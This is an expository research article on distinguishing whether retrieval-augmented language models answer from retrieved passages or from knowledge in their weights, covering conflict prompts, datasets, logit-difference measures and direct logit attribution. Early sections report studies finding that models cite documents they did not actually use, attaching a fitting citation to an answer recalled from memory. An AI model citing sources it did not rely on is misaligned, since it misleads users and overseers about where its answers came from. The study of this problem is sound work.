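# Separating stored knowledge from retrieved text inside retrieval-augmented language models

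## How a language model answers from retrieved text and from its weights

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of question answering in which a search system fetches text from a collection of documents and places it in the prompt of a language model, which then generates an answer. The model can draw on both the retrieved passage, or context, and its parametric knowledge, which is the information that training left in its weights, the billions of numbers that stay fixed while the model runs. The method takes its name from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which joined a pretrained text generator to an external "non-parametric" memory. Part of the appeal was that when the world changes, an operator can replace the external memory without changing the weights.

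Retrieved text sometimes conflicts with the knowledge stored in a model's weights. Suppose a user asks where a French company has its head office. The company recently moved to Lyon, and the retrieved passage gives the new location. Nearly all of the model's training text predates the move, so without any passage the model answers Paris. A prompt of this kind is a conflict prompt, with Lyon as the context answer and Paris as the memory answer. The model's output helps identify the source it used, since "Lyon" almost certainly comes at least partly from the passage, while "Paris" suggests the weights.

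Now suppose the company never moved. The passage gives Paris, the weights favour Paris, and the model outputs "Paris". The output doesn't show whether the model copied the word from the passage or would have produced it from the question alone. This situation is more common than a conflict, because retrieved text rarely contradicts what a model has stored. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the capital of Germany as an example. The answer "Berlin", with a citation to a document that names Berlin, looks the same whether the model took the city from the document or produced it from memory and then attached a document that fitted. The paper calls the second case post-rationalisation.

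Citations are therefore a limited guide to where an answer came from. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, Cohere's model for RAG, by taking short statements from its cited answers, appending them to other documents and asking again. When the new answer repeated the statement, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. This suggests that the model sometimes cites documents it did not use, but does not prove it, because the appended statement was in the prompt and may have influenced the answer.

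Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran a more direct test. They picked a number, such as a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the answer kept the original number, they counted the claim as coming from the weights. Across six open models of up to about 15 billion parameters, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of these memory-derived claims still carried a citation. An automatic check of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance at identifying these claims.

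Whether an answer came from retrieved text or from the model's weights matters for trust because a citation encourages readers to treat the cited passage as the evidence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and then cites a document that happens to confirm it. The answer is correct, but the system may keep giving it after the guidance changes. The source of an answer also determines how to fix an error. If a wrong answer of "Paris" came from an outdated document, the operator needs a better document collection. If the passage gave Lyon and the model still answered "Paris", better search will not help, and the operator has to change the prompt or the model.

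van Dort and Heuss argue that only the inside of the model can settle which source it used. That is perhaps too strong, given how much Abbas and colleagues learned by editing inputs, but an edited prompt is a different prompt, and the original run remains unexplained. Explaining it requires some account of what happens between prompt and answer.

### From tokens to a prediction

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT and most other current language models. The notation below follows *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

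A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It predicts one token, appends it to the text and repeats. The question about the head office thus comes down to a single step: the text so far ends with "The head office is in", and the model must score every token in its vocabulary as a continuation. (Assume that "Lyon" and "Paris" are one token each.)

The model first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, by looking the token up in a learned table. The vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector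 and everything that earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward layer (FFN), and each part makes one addition. For position $i$ in layer $l$:

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{Attn}^{l,h}\left(X_{\le i}^{l-1}\right)$$

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^{l}\left(x_i^{\text{mid},l}\right)$$

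Here $x_i^{l-1}$ is the residual stream entering the layer, $H$ is the number of attention heads, and $X_{\le i}^{l-1}$ contains the vectors at position $i$ and all earlier positions. The FFN uses only the vector at its own position, while attention also uses those at earlier positions.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Its output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{Attn}^{l,h}\left(X_{\le i}^{l-1}\right) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}^{l,h}\, x_j^{l-1} W_{OV}^{l,h}$$

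The attention weights $a_{i,j}$ are positive, add up to one, and determine how strongly the head attends to each available position. The head computes them by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each of these positions, and a better match gets a larger weight. The matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies by transforming the vector at the source position before the head adds the result to the vector at the current position.

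Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends is separable from what it writes. At the last position of the example prompt, one head might put most of its weight on "Lyon" in the passage and write a vector that favours "Lyon" as the next token. Another head with the same attention weights might transmit only that the word is a place name, or almost nothing. A large attention weight on the passage is therefore weak evidence that the passage shaped the answer.

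The FFN multiplies the vector at its position by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to restore the vector's original size. At the last position, it can use the passage only through information that attention has already brought there.

The equations leave out normalisation. Before each block, the model rescales the block's input to a standard size. Many current models do this by dividing the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplying each entry by a learned constant. Rescaling keeps training stable. It also means that adding the same vector has less effect when the stream is larger.

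After the last layer and a final normalisation, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the output matrix, also called the unembedding matrix, to get one score per vocabulary token. These scores are logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total, so that for any two tokens

$$\frac{p(\text{Lyon})}{p(\text{Paris})} = e^{\,z_{\text{Lyon}} - z_{\text{Paris}}}$$

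where $z$ is the logit. Only the difference matters for the contest between the two answers. If the logit of "Lyon" is higher by 1, "Lyon" is about 2.7 times as probable. And because the final vector is a sum, each logit is, apart from the complication of the final normalisation, a sum of one contribution per head and per FFN, which is what makes a layer-by-layer account possible at all.

Some recent large models depart from this textbook design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a 1.6-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes several parallel residual streams instead of one, with the update $X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)$. The matrix $A_l$ combines the streams into one input for the block $F_l$, $C_l$ distributes the block's output across the streams, and $B_l$ mixes the streams with each other. Anything an early layer writes passes through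 every later mixing matrix before it reaches the output, and these matrices depend on the input. Each FFN consists of many smaller networks, and the model activates only a few of them per token. Attention works partly on compressed entries that pool neighbouring tokens, so an attention weight does not always correspond to a single word. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with several streams to study it, and they note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. Most research on RAG uses ordinary single-stream models, often Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so its results may not transfer to the newer designs.

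### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The idea that FFNs hold a model's facts goes back largely to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. In a standard transformer these layers contain about two thirds of the parameters, and until then most research had concentrated on attention. Geva and colleagues pointed out that the computation in an FFN can be written as

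$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{u} m_u v_u, \qquad m_u = g(x \cdot k_u)$$

where each $k_u$ comes from the first matrix, each $v_u$ from the second, and $g$ is the non-linear function. This has nearly the form of a lookup in a memory. The input activates those "keys" $k_u$ that it resembles, and the layer returns a mixture of the corresponding "values" $v_u$, weighted by how strongly each key responded.

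This is algebra and holds for any FFN, trained or not. Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text to find out what the keys and values contain. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys, collected the 25 training fragments that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as every fragment ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers they more often concerned meaning. For example, one key was activated by text about television shows.

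For the values, they multiplied each $v_u$ by the output matrix to find its highest-scoring token, then compared that token with the one that followed the text fragment that most strongly activated the key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers. The match rate then rose to 3.5%, against 0.0004% for random guessing. Some upper-layer values therefore promote a plausible continuation of the text that activates their key, but more than 96% fail this strict test. A layer also usually retrieves many entries at once. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the highest-scoring token for the layer's whole output differed from that of every individual value.

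The experiments examined patterns of text and did not test recall of facts. One of the clearest values in the paper promotes "each" after phrases like "bees and wasps resemble", a regularity of English that is little evidence of where a model stores a company's address. Later papers have often gone further. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an influential method for detecting answers that depart from a correct passage, cites Geva and colleagues for the view that FFNs mainly store knowledge. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is more guarded, presenting knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the FFN among others. A survey, *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), lists storage in FFNs as one hypothesis, alongside a rival hypothesis that attention matters more for storing knowledge.

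### The working hypothesis

Most research on RAG assumes that attention takes information from the retrieved passage, while feed-forward layers supply what the weights have stored. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) contrasts what the model "reads" with what it "recalls". Sun and colleagues use the same division to build two scores, one from attention heads and one from feed-forward layers, and describe them as "intuitive proxies" that may not be exact. If this division holds, separating the two sources becomes tractable, because attention and feed-forward layers add to the residual stream separately.

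The passage sits at earlier positions in the prompt, and attention is the only route from there to the last position, so the model can answer "Lyon" from the passage only if some attention head carries the information across. Experiments show that a few heads carry much of this information. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reviews earlier studies that identified a sparse set of "retrieval heads", which copy text out of long prompts. In *HeadMem* (2026), disabling 16 such heads in a Llama model with 1,024 heads cut its score on a long-context test from 82.5 to 54.4, while disabling random sets of 16 heads from the same layers left a median score of 79.3. The same retrieval heads missed evidence that shared no token with the question, so they seem to work largely by matching words.

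The hypothesis also requires that heads carry little besides the passage and that FFNs add little that came from the passage, but the update equations guarantee neither. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is also learned in training, so a head that attends to the company's name in the question could write "Paris" because its own weights associate the two. Elhage and colleagues found stored associations of this general kind in toy transformers that had no FFNs. An FFN at the position of the company's name might also retrieve "Paris" from the weights, after which a head copies it to the last position. In a tally by component, this stored fact would be counted as attention's contribution. The reverse mistake is also possible, because the FFN at the last position operates on what attention has just delivered and may only be strengthening "Lyon".

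It therefore seems best to treat the division of labour as a hypothesis to test. Dassen and colleagues start from this division, but they found stronger FFN activity at correct citations than at false ones.

### Agreement, contribution and dependence

The question "Which source did the answer come from?" can mean at least three things, and much confusion in this literature comes from measuring one and reporting another.

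One meaning is agreement, in which an answer comes from the source that contains it. Anyone can check this by comparing texts, without access to the model's internals. The comparison identifies the source in the conflict prompt, where "Lyon" agrees with the passage and "Paris" with the weights, but not when both sources give "Paris".

Another question is about contribution, meaning which components wrote the answer into the residual stream in a single run as it actually happened. One could find, say, that a dozen heads in the upper layers did most to raise "Lyon" above "Paris". To conclude anything about the passage from this, one has to assume the working hypothesis or show by other means what information those heads were carrying.

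The remaining meaning is dependence, which is whether the answer would change if a source were absent. Dependence compares two runs, one with the source and one without, and it can differ from contribution in both directions. Suppose the passage and the weights both give "Paris", and in the actual run the attention heads copied the word from the passage. If the passage is deleted, the model still answers "Paris", now from the weights, so the passage contributed to the answer but the answer did not depend on it. Or suppose the passage never mentions a city and only establishes which of two companies with the same name the user means. Deleting it may change the answer completely, even though the city came from the weights. Deleting a passage is easy, but nobody knows how to delete one fact from a model's weights without changing anything else.

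Abbas and colleagues showed how much the choice of question matters in practice. They classified claims as memory-derived or passage-derived by editing the passages, then tested how well other methods could recover that classification. They measured this by AUC, here the chance that a method ranks a random memory-derived claim above a random passage-derived one; guessing gives 0.5. Deleting passages one at a time and measuring how much less likely the claim became gave AUCs of only 0.54 to 0.67. Their explanation is that deleting a passage removes support for a claim but doesn't force the model to choose between rival answers, so a model that has the fact in its weights, or in a second passage, can still produce it.

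Comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages at the disputed token did better, with an average of 0.79, but this signal mostly reflected what was already stored in the model's weights. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models tested, could produce the answer without a passage for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passage for 191 of those. The presence of a fact in the weights is therefore a poor guide to whether the model used it, and a study of use has to begin with prompts in which the passage and the weights support different answers.

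## Choosing test questions whose answer source is known

Before writing a conflict prompt, a researcher has to find out which answer the model has stored. A passage that gives "Lyon" creates a conflict only if the model has stored a different answer, such as "Paris". The usual method is a closed-book test, in which the model answers the question without a passage. Models differ in what they have learned, so the researcher has to test each one separately.

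A single answer is weak evidence that a model has stored a fact, because a small change in the question may change the answer. *Task Matters* (2025), a study of conflicts between context and memory, counts a fact as stored only if the model gives the same answer under every wording of the prompt and rejects the competing answers. The paper treats the resulting set as a lower bound on what the model has stored. The test will miss some stored facts, but losing usable questions seems better than keeping doubtful ones. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) instead uses a graded measure, semantic entropy, which captures how much a model's answers to one question vary in meaning.

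A model can give the same answer under every wording of a question and still be guessing. Many French companies have their head office in Paris, so a model that knows nothing about a particular French company might still consistently answer "Paris". Researchers can check for this by asking the same question about invented French companies. If the model answers "Paris" for those too, its answer for the real company may reflect a general expectation rather than a stored fact about it. Both kinds of answer come from the weights, but the distinction matters to anyone trying to find the layer that retrieves a particular fact.

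### Four versions of each prompt

With the memory answer in hand, the researcher writes four prompts around the same question.

| Version | Passage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | None | Shows the memory answer and how strongly the model favours it |
| Agreeing | Gives Paris | Supplies a relevant passage without a conflict |
| Conflicting | The same text with Lyon in place of Paris | Sets the two sources against each other |
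| Irrelevant | Text of similar length on another subject | Shows the effect of having any passage at all |

The agreeing version cannot show whether "Paris" came from stored knowledge or from the retrieved text, however probable the model makes that answer, but it is a useful comparison for the conflicting version. The two prompts have the same length and differ only in one city, so a difference in the model's behaviour must come from that city.

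Other details of the prompt also affect the answer. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, asked models about the colours of familiar things and supplied passages with false claims, such as that grass is purple. They balanced the colours across conditions so that a model's general tendency to produce one colour word could not be mistaken for a preference for one source. They also found that models followed a claim more often when the prompt described it as definite than as an unverified rumour, so the agreeing and conflicting passages should sound equally authoritative.

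The instructions around the passage also matter. In *The HalluRAG Dataset*, Ridder and Schilling (2024) found that Llama 2 7B's rate of unsupported sentences was about 16% with one prompt template and 32% to 40% with another. When a prompt contains several passages, their order needs care too. *MillStone* (2025) reports that earlier work on the ConflictBank dataset found that larger models favour evidence that comes later.

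### Facts the model does not know

If the model fails the closed-book test, it has no stored answer for the passage to conflict with. An answer of "Lyon" then shows only that the model can read the passage, not that it prefers the passage to its own memory. Suppose a model follows the passage on 60% of the questions where it has a stored answer and on all of those where it has none. If the test set had equal numbers of both, the overall rate would be 80%, which is not the rate for either group.

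These questions are still worth keeping as a separate group because they show how the model uses a passage when no stored fact competes with it. Ridder and Schilling built HalluRAG entirely from such questions. They took sentences from English Wikipedia articles newer than 22 February 2024, after the models they tested were trained, and checked that the sentences' references were no older. Choosing facts by date gives better evidence that the model has not stored them than a closed-book test, which can miss a stored fact that the model fails to produce on request. This method rules out recall of the fact, but the model can still guess the answer from other things it learned in training.

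### Ready-made conflicts

Several datasets supply large numbers of conflicts. *MillStone* reports that ConflictBank has 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence drawn from the database Wikidata. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) converts various existing benchmarks into pairs of a memory answer and a context answer. For MacNoise, which alters retrieved passages, it uses the original answer as the memory answer and the replacement as the context answer. It does much the same for ParaConflict, a collection of synthetic factual conflicts, using the version that embeds the false answer in a natural-sounding passage.

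The benchmarks on its list do not all test the same thing. MemoTrap instructs the model to complete a memorised phrase with a different ending, so it measures instruction following more than use of evidence. CRAG contains web-style passages, some of them outdated, noisy or competing. These passages are closer to what a search system returns, but they can make it unclear which answer the context supports.

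*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between context and memory, conflicts among passages, and inconsistencies within the model's memory. A conflict prompt should contain only the first kind. If one passage gives Lyon and another gives Paris, an answer of "Paris" is no longer evidence that the model drew on its weights.

These datasets also label the original answer as the memory answer, which is correct only if the model has learned it, so the closed-book test is necessary even with a ready-made dataset. Testing only one wording of each conflict is probably not enough. *Memory vs. Context?* describes earlier work in which some attention heads switched between favouring the context and favouring memory after the degree of conflict changed slightly.

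### Which token to measure

Each token of an answer has its own pass through the layers, so a researcher has to choose the position at which to measure.

The simplest place to measure is the first token of the answer, because both cities are still possible at that point. However, a chat model may open with a phrase such as "Based on the passage", so the answer's position varies between responses. Shih and colleagues avoided this by ending the prompt with the start of an answer, "The grass is", and comparing the scores of twelve colours, each a single token. This makes measurement easy but limits the questions to those with very short answers. It also hides cases in which the model would otherwise have said that it did not know.

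Many names take several tokens. "New York" and "New Delhi" may share their first one, so the contest begins only at the second. A researcher can put "New" in the prompt and measure there, provided the model was likely to write "New" in the first place. Another option is to score the complete answer by adding the log-probabilities of its $T$ tokens:

$$\log P(a_1,\dots,a_T \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1,\dots,a_{t-1})$$

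Each additional token can only lower this total, which puts longer names at a disadvantage. This matters less when the researcher scores the same two names in all four versions of the prompt and measures how the gap between their totals changes. Raw logits are not suitable for such a sum. Softmax divides by a different normalizing term at each position, so logits from different positions are not on a common scale.

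The later tokens of a name can also come from a different source than the first. Once the model has written the first token of a rare place name, it may complete the spelling from its weights even though the passage supplied the name. A researcher measuring at those later tokens would detect stored knowledge and could easily misattribute the whole answer to it.

Sun and colleagues instead compute their scores at every token of the response and average them. This suits long answers, where nobody knows in advance which word will be wrong, but it dilutes the evidence of any single error. Responses to questions in RAGTruth, a widely used dataset described below, average 119 words. One false number would account for about a hundredth of the average score, and the rest would come largely from words like "the" and from correct statements.

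Studies of citations can measure at the digit that identifies the cited document, when the model is choosing a document and has often already written the claim. Strong attention to a document at the digit is therefore compatible with the post-rationalisation that Wallat and colleagues describe, in which the model recalls an answer and then finds a document to match. Identifying where the claim came from requires measuring while the model is writing the claim.

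### Measures that need only the output

Some measurements show how much the answer depends on the retrieved passage without requiring access to the model's layers. Any account of the model's internals should be consistent with them.

For a single-token answer, the natural measure is the logit difference. It is the logit of the context answer minus that of the memory answer, but in the agreeing version these are the same word and the difference is always zero. The solution is to keep the same two tokens throughout. Let $d = z_{\text{Lyon}} - z_{\text{Paris}}$ in every version of the prompt. The effect of swapping the passage is then

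$$\Delta_{\text{swap}} = d_{\text{conflicting}} - d_{\text{agreeing}}$$

A value of 2 means that changing the city in the passage multiplies the odds of "Lyon" against "Paris" by $e^2$, or about 7.4. The model may still answer "Paris" if its stored knowledge favors that answer strongly enough, and the version without a passage shows how strongly it does. Comparing the version with an irrelevant passage to the one without a passage shows how much $d$ changes just because text is present.

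The logit difference covers only two tokens, whereas *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025), a method for detecting unsupported answers, uses the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It runs the model over the same response twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with documents from another example in the dataset. At each token, it calculates the distance between the two predictions using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

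MMD starts from a similarity between pairs of tokens. Draw two tokens at random from the first prediction and note their average similarity, then do the same for the second prediction. Add the two averages, and subtract twice the average similarity between a token from the first prediction and a token from the second. If the predictions are identical, the result is zero. Written out, with $P$ for the probabilities given the real documents and $Q$ for those given the random ones:

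$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \sum_{u,v} P(u)P(v)\,k(u,v) + \sum_{u,v} Q(u)Q(v)\,k(u,v) - 2\sum_{u,v} P(u)Q(v)\,k(u,v)$$

$$k(u,v) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{E_u \cdot E_v}{\lVert E_u \rVert\,\lVert E_v \rVert}\right)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are tokens in the vocabulary, and $E_u$ is the embedding vector of token $u$. The similarity $k$ runs from 0, for vectors pointing in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors pointing the same way. Yeh and colleagues use only the top 100 tokens to save computation.

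If the model gives "Lyon" probability 1 with the real documents and "Paris" probability 1 with the random ones, the first two sums are each 1 and the result is $2 - 2k(\text{Lyon},\text{Paris})$. If the cosine between the two embeddings is 0.6, then $k$ is 0.8 and the result is 0.4. Two words with a cosine of 0 would give 1. A complete switch between two cities thus scores lower than a switch between unrelated words. This is a drawback for conflict prompts, where the competing answers are usually of the same kind. With this choice of $k$, and with each embedding scaled to length one, the formula equals half the squared distance between the two average embeddings, so quite different predictions can score zero if their averages are the same.

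Names that span several tokens are also a problem here. Both runs receive the earlier tokens of the response, so both may predict the rest of a name after its first token. The distance then falls towards zero even if the name came from the passage.

The coarsest measure is the change in accuracy when a system adds retrieval. It works even for models whose weights and probabilities are private. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) generated questions from Wikipedia, company filings, US law and patents. Some questions require combining up to four facts. Cho and Lee tested GPT-5 Mini with and without retrieved text, averaged the results over nine search systems, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers.

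| Domain | Correct without retrieval (%) | Correct with retrieval (%) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 73.69 | 80.81 | 7.12 |
| Finance | 42.33 | 55.85 | 13.52 |
| Law | 26.12 | 45.82 | 19.70 |
| Patents | 25.00 | 58.40 | 33.40 |

Retrieval helped most where the model had the least stored knowledge. The model may have taken most of its correct answers from the retrieved passages, including many it could have given from memory, so the 7.12-point gain for Wikipedia does not measure the share of answers that came from the passages.

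The gain is also a net figure, because retrieval can make a model miss questions it would otherwise answer correctly. Cho and Lee separately examined questions that the model answered correctly on its own but for which the search did not return all the necessary evidence. With that incomplete text in the prompt, the model answered only 9.6% of them correctly on Wikipedia and around 50% in the other domains, often declining to answer. This effect could distort any measure that uses random or irrelevant documents. A model that correctly answers "Paris" on its own may stop doing so when given an unrelated passage, and LUMINA's distance would then record heavy use of the real passage, whether or not the model needed it.

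### What the labels in common datasets record

Conflict prompts are artificial, and most work on detecting unsupported answers uses responses that models produced in ordinary RAG tasks. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *RAGTruth* that errors provoked by deliberately misleading prompts can differ substantially from natural ones. Their dataset is still used, for instance in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Sun and colleagues tested their method on RAGTruth and Dolly (AC), where AC stands for "accurate context", and Yeh and colleagues used RAGTruth and HalluRAG.

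| Dataset | Contents | Tasks | Who labelled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 17,790 responses by six models to 2,965 inputs | Question answering, news summaries, descriptions of businesses from structured data | Two people per response, with a third review where they differed considerably |
| Dolly (AC) | Responses by Llama models; total not stated | Summaries, question answering from a given text, information extraction | Three annotators with graduate-level qualifications |
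| HalluRAG | 19,731 sentences by three models | Question answering | GPT-4o, checked against 274 human labels |

Dolly (AC) provides limited evidence because it seems to contain only about 40 to 60 unsupported answers per model, judging by most of the recall figures that Sun and colleagues report.

RAGTruth's annotators marked each stretch of a response that contradicted the input or added something the input did not support. They found at least one in 43.1% of responses. The two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on the exact stretches. Some labeling errors remain. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort a sample of their detector's apparent mistakes on RAGTruth, and it classified 32% of the false alarms and 16% of the misses as labeling errors.

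A more basic limitation is that the labels compare a response with its input and do not record where the response came from. In one example from Niu and colleagues, the passage recommends 3D ultrasound scans between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model wrote that the best pictures come between 20 and 32 weeks. The annotators rightly marked this as a conflict, but the wrong numbers appear in the passage, so the model most likely misread it. Another 1,642 of the 14,289 marked stretches of text arose because the structured data left a field empty and the model treated the blank as a "no". These also look like reading errors, with no sign of a conflicting fact in the weights.

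The annotators marked 1,928 stretches as possibly true but absent from the input. These are better candidates for stored knowledge, and they make up about 29% of the marked text in question answering and much less in the other tasks. Even these stretches could be lucky guesses, and unmarked text is no more informative about its source because it agrees with the input.

HalluRAG comes closest to labelling the source of each answer. Its facts are newer than the models' training, so a correct and specific answer almost certainly came from the passage. Half of its prompts contain the relevant passage. The other half contain unrelated text, and the correct response to those is that the answer is missing. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones for 97.8% of the sentences checked. However, using new facts means that an unsupported answer may be a misreading or an invention, but cannot be an older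 stored fact overriding the passage unless the question also had an answer before the training cut-off. GPT-4o also wrote the questions, and Ridder and Schilling note that their wording stays close to that of the passages, which probably makes copying easier than it would be in practice.

Researchers can add some of the missing information by running closed-book tests on a labelled dataset. Sun and colleagues took RAGTruth responses with no unsupported content, asked the model again without the documents, and kept the cases it still answered correctly. They compared these with the unsupported responses, which they had not tested this way. The two groups therefore differ in whether the answer was supported and probably also in how much the model knew. Splitting both groups by closed-book result would separate these differences.

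## Dividing the final prediction among the layers

A model that answers "Lyon" to the conflict prompt has followed the passage, but some of its layers may have pushed the prediction towards "Paris". A researcher can identify those layers because the final residual vector is a sum with one term per block. The logit difference between the two cities can be written as a similar sum if the final normalisation is handled carefully.

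Write $x^0$ for the vector of the prompt's last token before any layer has acted, $a^l$ for the combined output of the attention heads in layer $l$ at that position, and $f^l$ for the output of the FFN. After the last layer, $L$, the residual stream is

$$x^L = x^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^l + f^l\right)$$

Let $s$ be the scale by which the final normalisation divides this vector, $\gamma$ the vector of its learned constants, and $u_{\text{Lyon}}$ and $u_{\text{Paris}}$ the columns of the output matrix for the two cities. The logit difference is then

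$$d = \frac{x^L \cdot v}{s}, \qquad v = \gamma \odot \left(u_{\text{Lyon}} - u_{\text{Paris}}\right)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The dot product with $v$ measures how strongly a vector favours "Lyon" over "Paris". Since the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products,

$$d = \frac{x^0 \cdot v}{s} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\frac{a^l \cdot v}{s} + \frac{f^l \cdot v}{s}\right)$$

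Each term is the direct contribution of one component, and researchers call the calculation direct logit attribution. GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned vector. $v$ can absorb the subtraction, and the added vector contributes the same amount for every prompt.

The calculation works for a difference between two logits but not for a probability, which depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) note in *Surrogate Fidelity* that anyone who can see the log-probabilities of "Lyon" and "Paris" can compute $d$ by subtraction, even for a closed model. Dividing $d$ among the layers, however, requires access to the model's internals.

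### A worked example

This example uses a two-layer model with invented numbers. The raw contribution is the dot product with $v$ before normalisation, and the scale $s$ is 2.

| Component | Raw contribution toward "Lyon" | Direct contribution to $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Attention-1 | +0.6 | +0.3 |
| FFN-1 | -0.4 | -0.2 |
| Attention-2 | +3.0 | +1.5 |
| FFN-2 | -1.8 | -0.9 |
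| Total | 1.6 | 0.8 |

If "Lyon" and "Paris" are the only candidates, a logit difference of 0.8 gives "Lyon" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.8})$, or 0.69.

Together, the two attention blocks contribute +1.8 and the two FFNs contribute -1.1. The working hypothesis predicts this pattern when the passage prevails over memory, although the arithmetic does not show that attention's +1.8 came from the passage. Signed amounts are better than percentages for reporting such results, because attention's share of the final 0.8 would be 225% and the FFNs' share would be -138%.

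The embedding term comes from the last token of the prompt, the word "in". Elhage and colleagues point out that this path, which runs from the token vector straight to the output, can express only which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The term's raw value is the same for every prompt that ends with "in", regardless of the passage.

### What the division assumes

| Assumption | Is it exact? |
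|---|---|
| Every block adds its output to one stream | Yes, in models with a single residual stream |
| The scale $s$ keeps its value from this run | Yes for dividing up $d$; only approximately for predicting the effect of removing a component |
| Only direct paths count | This is a choice about what to measure, and it omits effects through later blocks |
| The output direction $v$ is fixed | Yes, once the researcher has picked two tokens; all other tokens drop out |

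Counting only direct paths can misrepresent which components mattered. Attention-1 gets +0.3 for what it wrote toward "Lyon" itself. Suppose it also brought in the company's name, and attention-2 needed that name to find the right sentence in the passage. Much of attention-2's +1.5 then depended on attention-1, but direct logit attribution credits all of it to attention-2. Similarly, FFN-2 computed its output from a stream that already contained what attention-2 had written, and its output might have been quite different without it.

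Ranking attention heads by their direct contributions to the answer can give very different results from ranking them by activation patching. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, ranked heads by their direct contributions to the correct answer. For two models they also used activation patching, which replaces a head's output with its output from another run and lets all later layers respond. The two top-ten lists shared two heads for Qwen3-8B and three for Gemma-3-12B. The methods agreed more closely on the region, with both placing most of their top heads in the upper layers. Gema and colleagues also warn that direct scores may be more accurate near the output, which would bias them toward late layers.

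The choice of tokens matters because $v$ only compares "Lyon" with "Paris". FFN-2's contribution of -0.9 means that it raised the score of "Paris" relative to "Lyon", but it may have raised or lowered both scores. A block could have a contribution of zero even if it did the most to stop the model from saying that it didn't know. If the leading candidates were actually "Lyon" and "Marseille", the researcher would have to compute a new $v$, and the contributions could be quite different.

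### The final normalisation

The scale $s$ causes most of the technical trouble. The equation for $d$ uses the fixed value of $s$ that the model computed in this run, so the contributions add up exactly. But $s$ depends on the whole vector and hence on every component. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the result as a competition in which normalisation shrinks the contributions of all the other components when one writes a larger vector, and increases them when one disappears.

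Subtracting FFN-2's output from the final vector raises the raw total from 1.6 to 3.4. With the scale frozen at 2, the logit difference $d$ rises by 0.9 to 1.7, as the table implies. But if the shorter vector has a scale of 1.7, $d$ becomes 2.0, and the true direct effect of FFN-2 was -1.2. Even a component whose output has no part along $v$ can change $d$ by changing the scale. If removing it lowered the scale from 2 to 1.6, $d$ would rise from 0.8 to 1.0.

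Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error from freezing the normalisation scale in GPT-2 Small. For every attention head, on 1,000 text sequences, they compared the frozen-scale contribution with the true direct effect, which is the change from subtracting the head's output and normalising again. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

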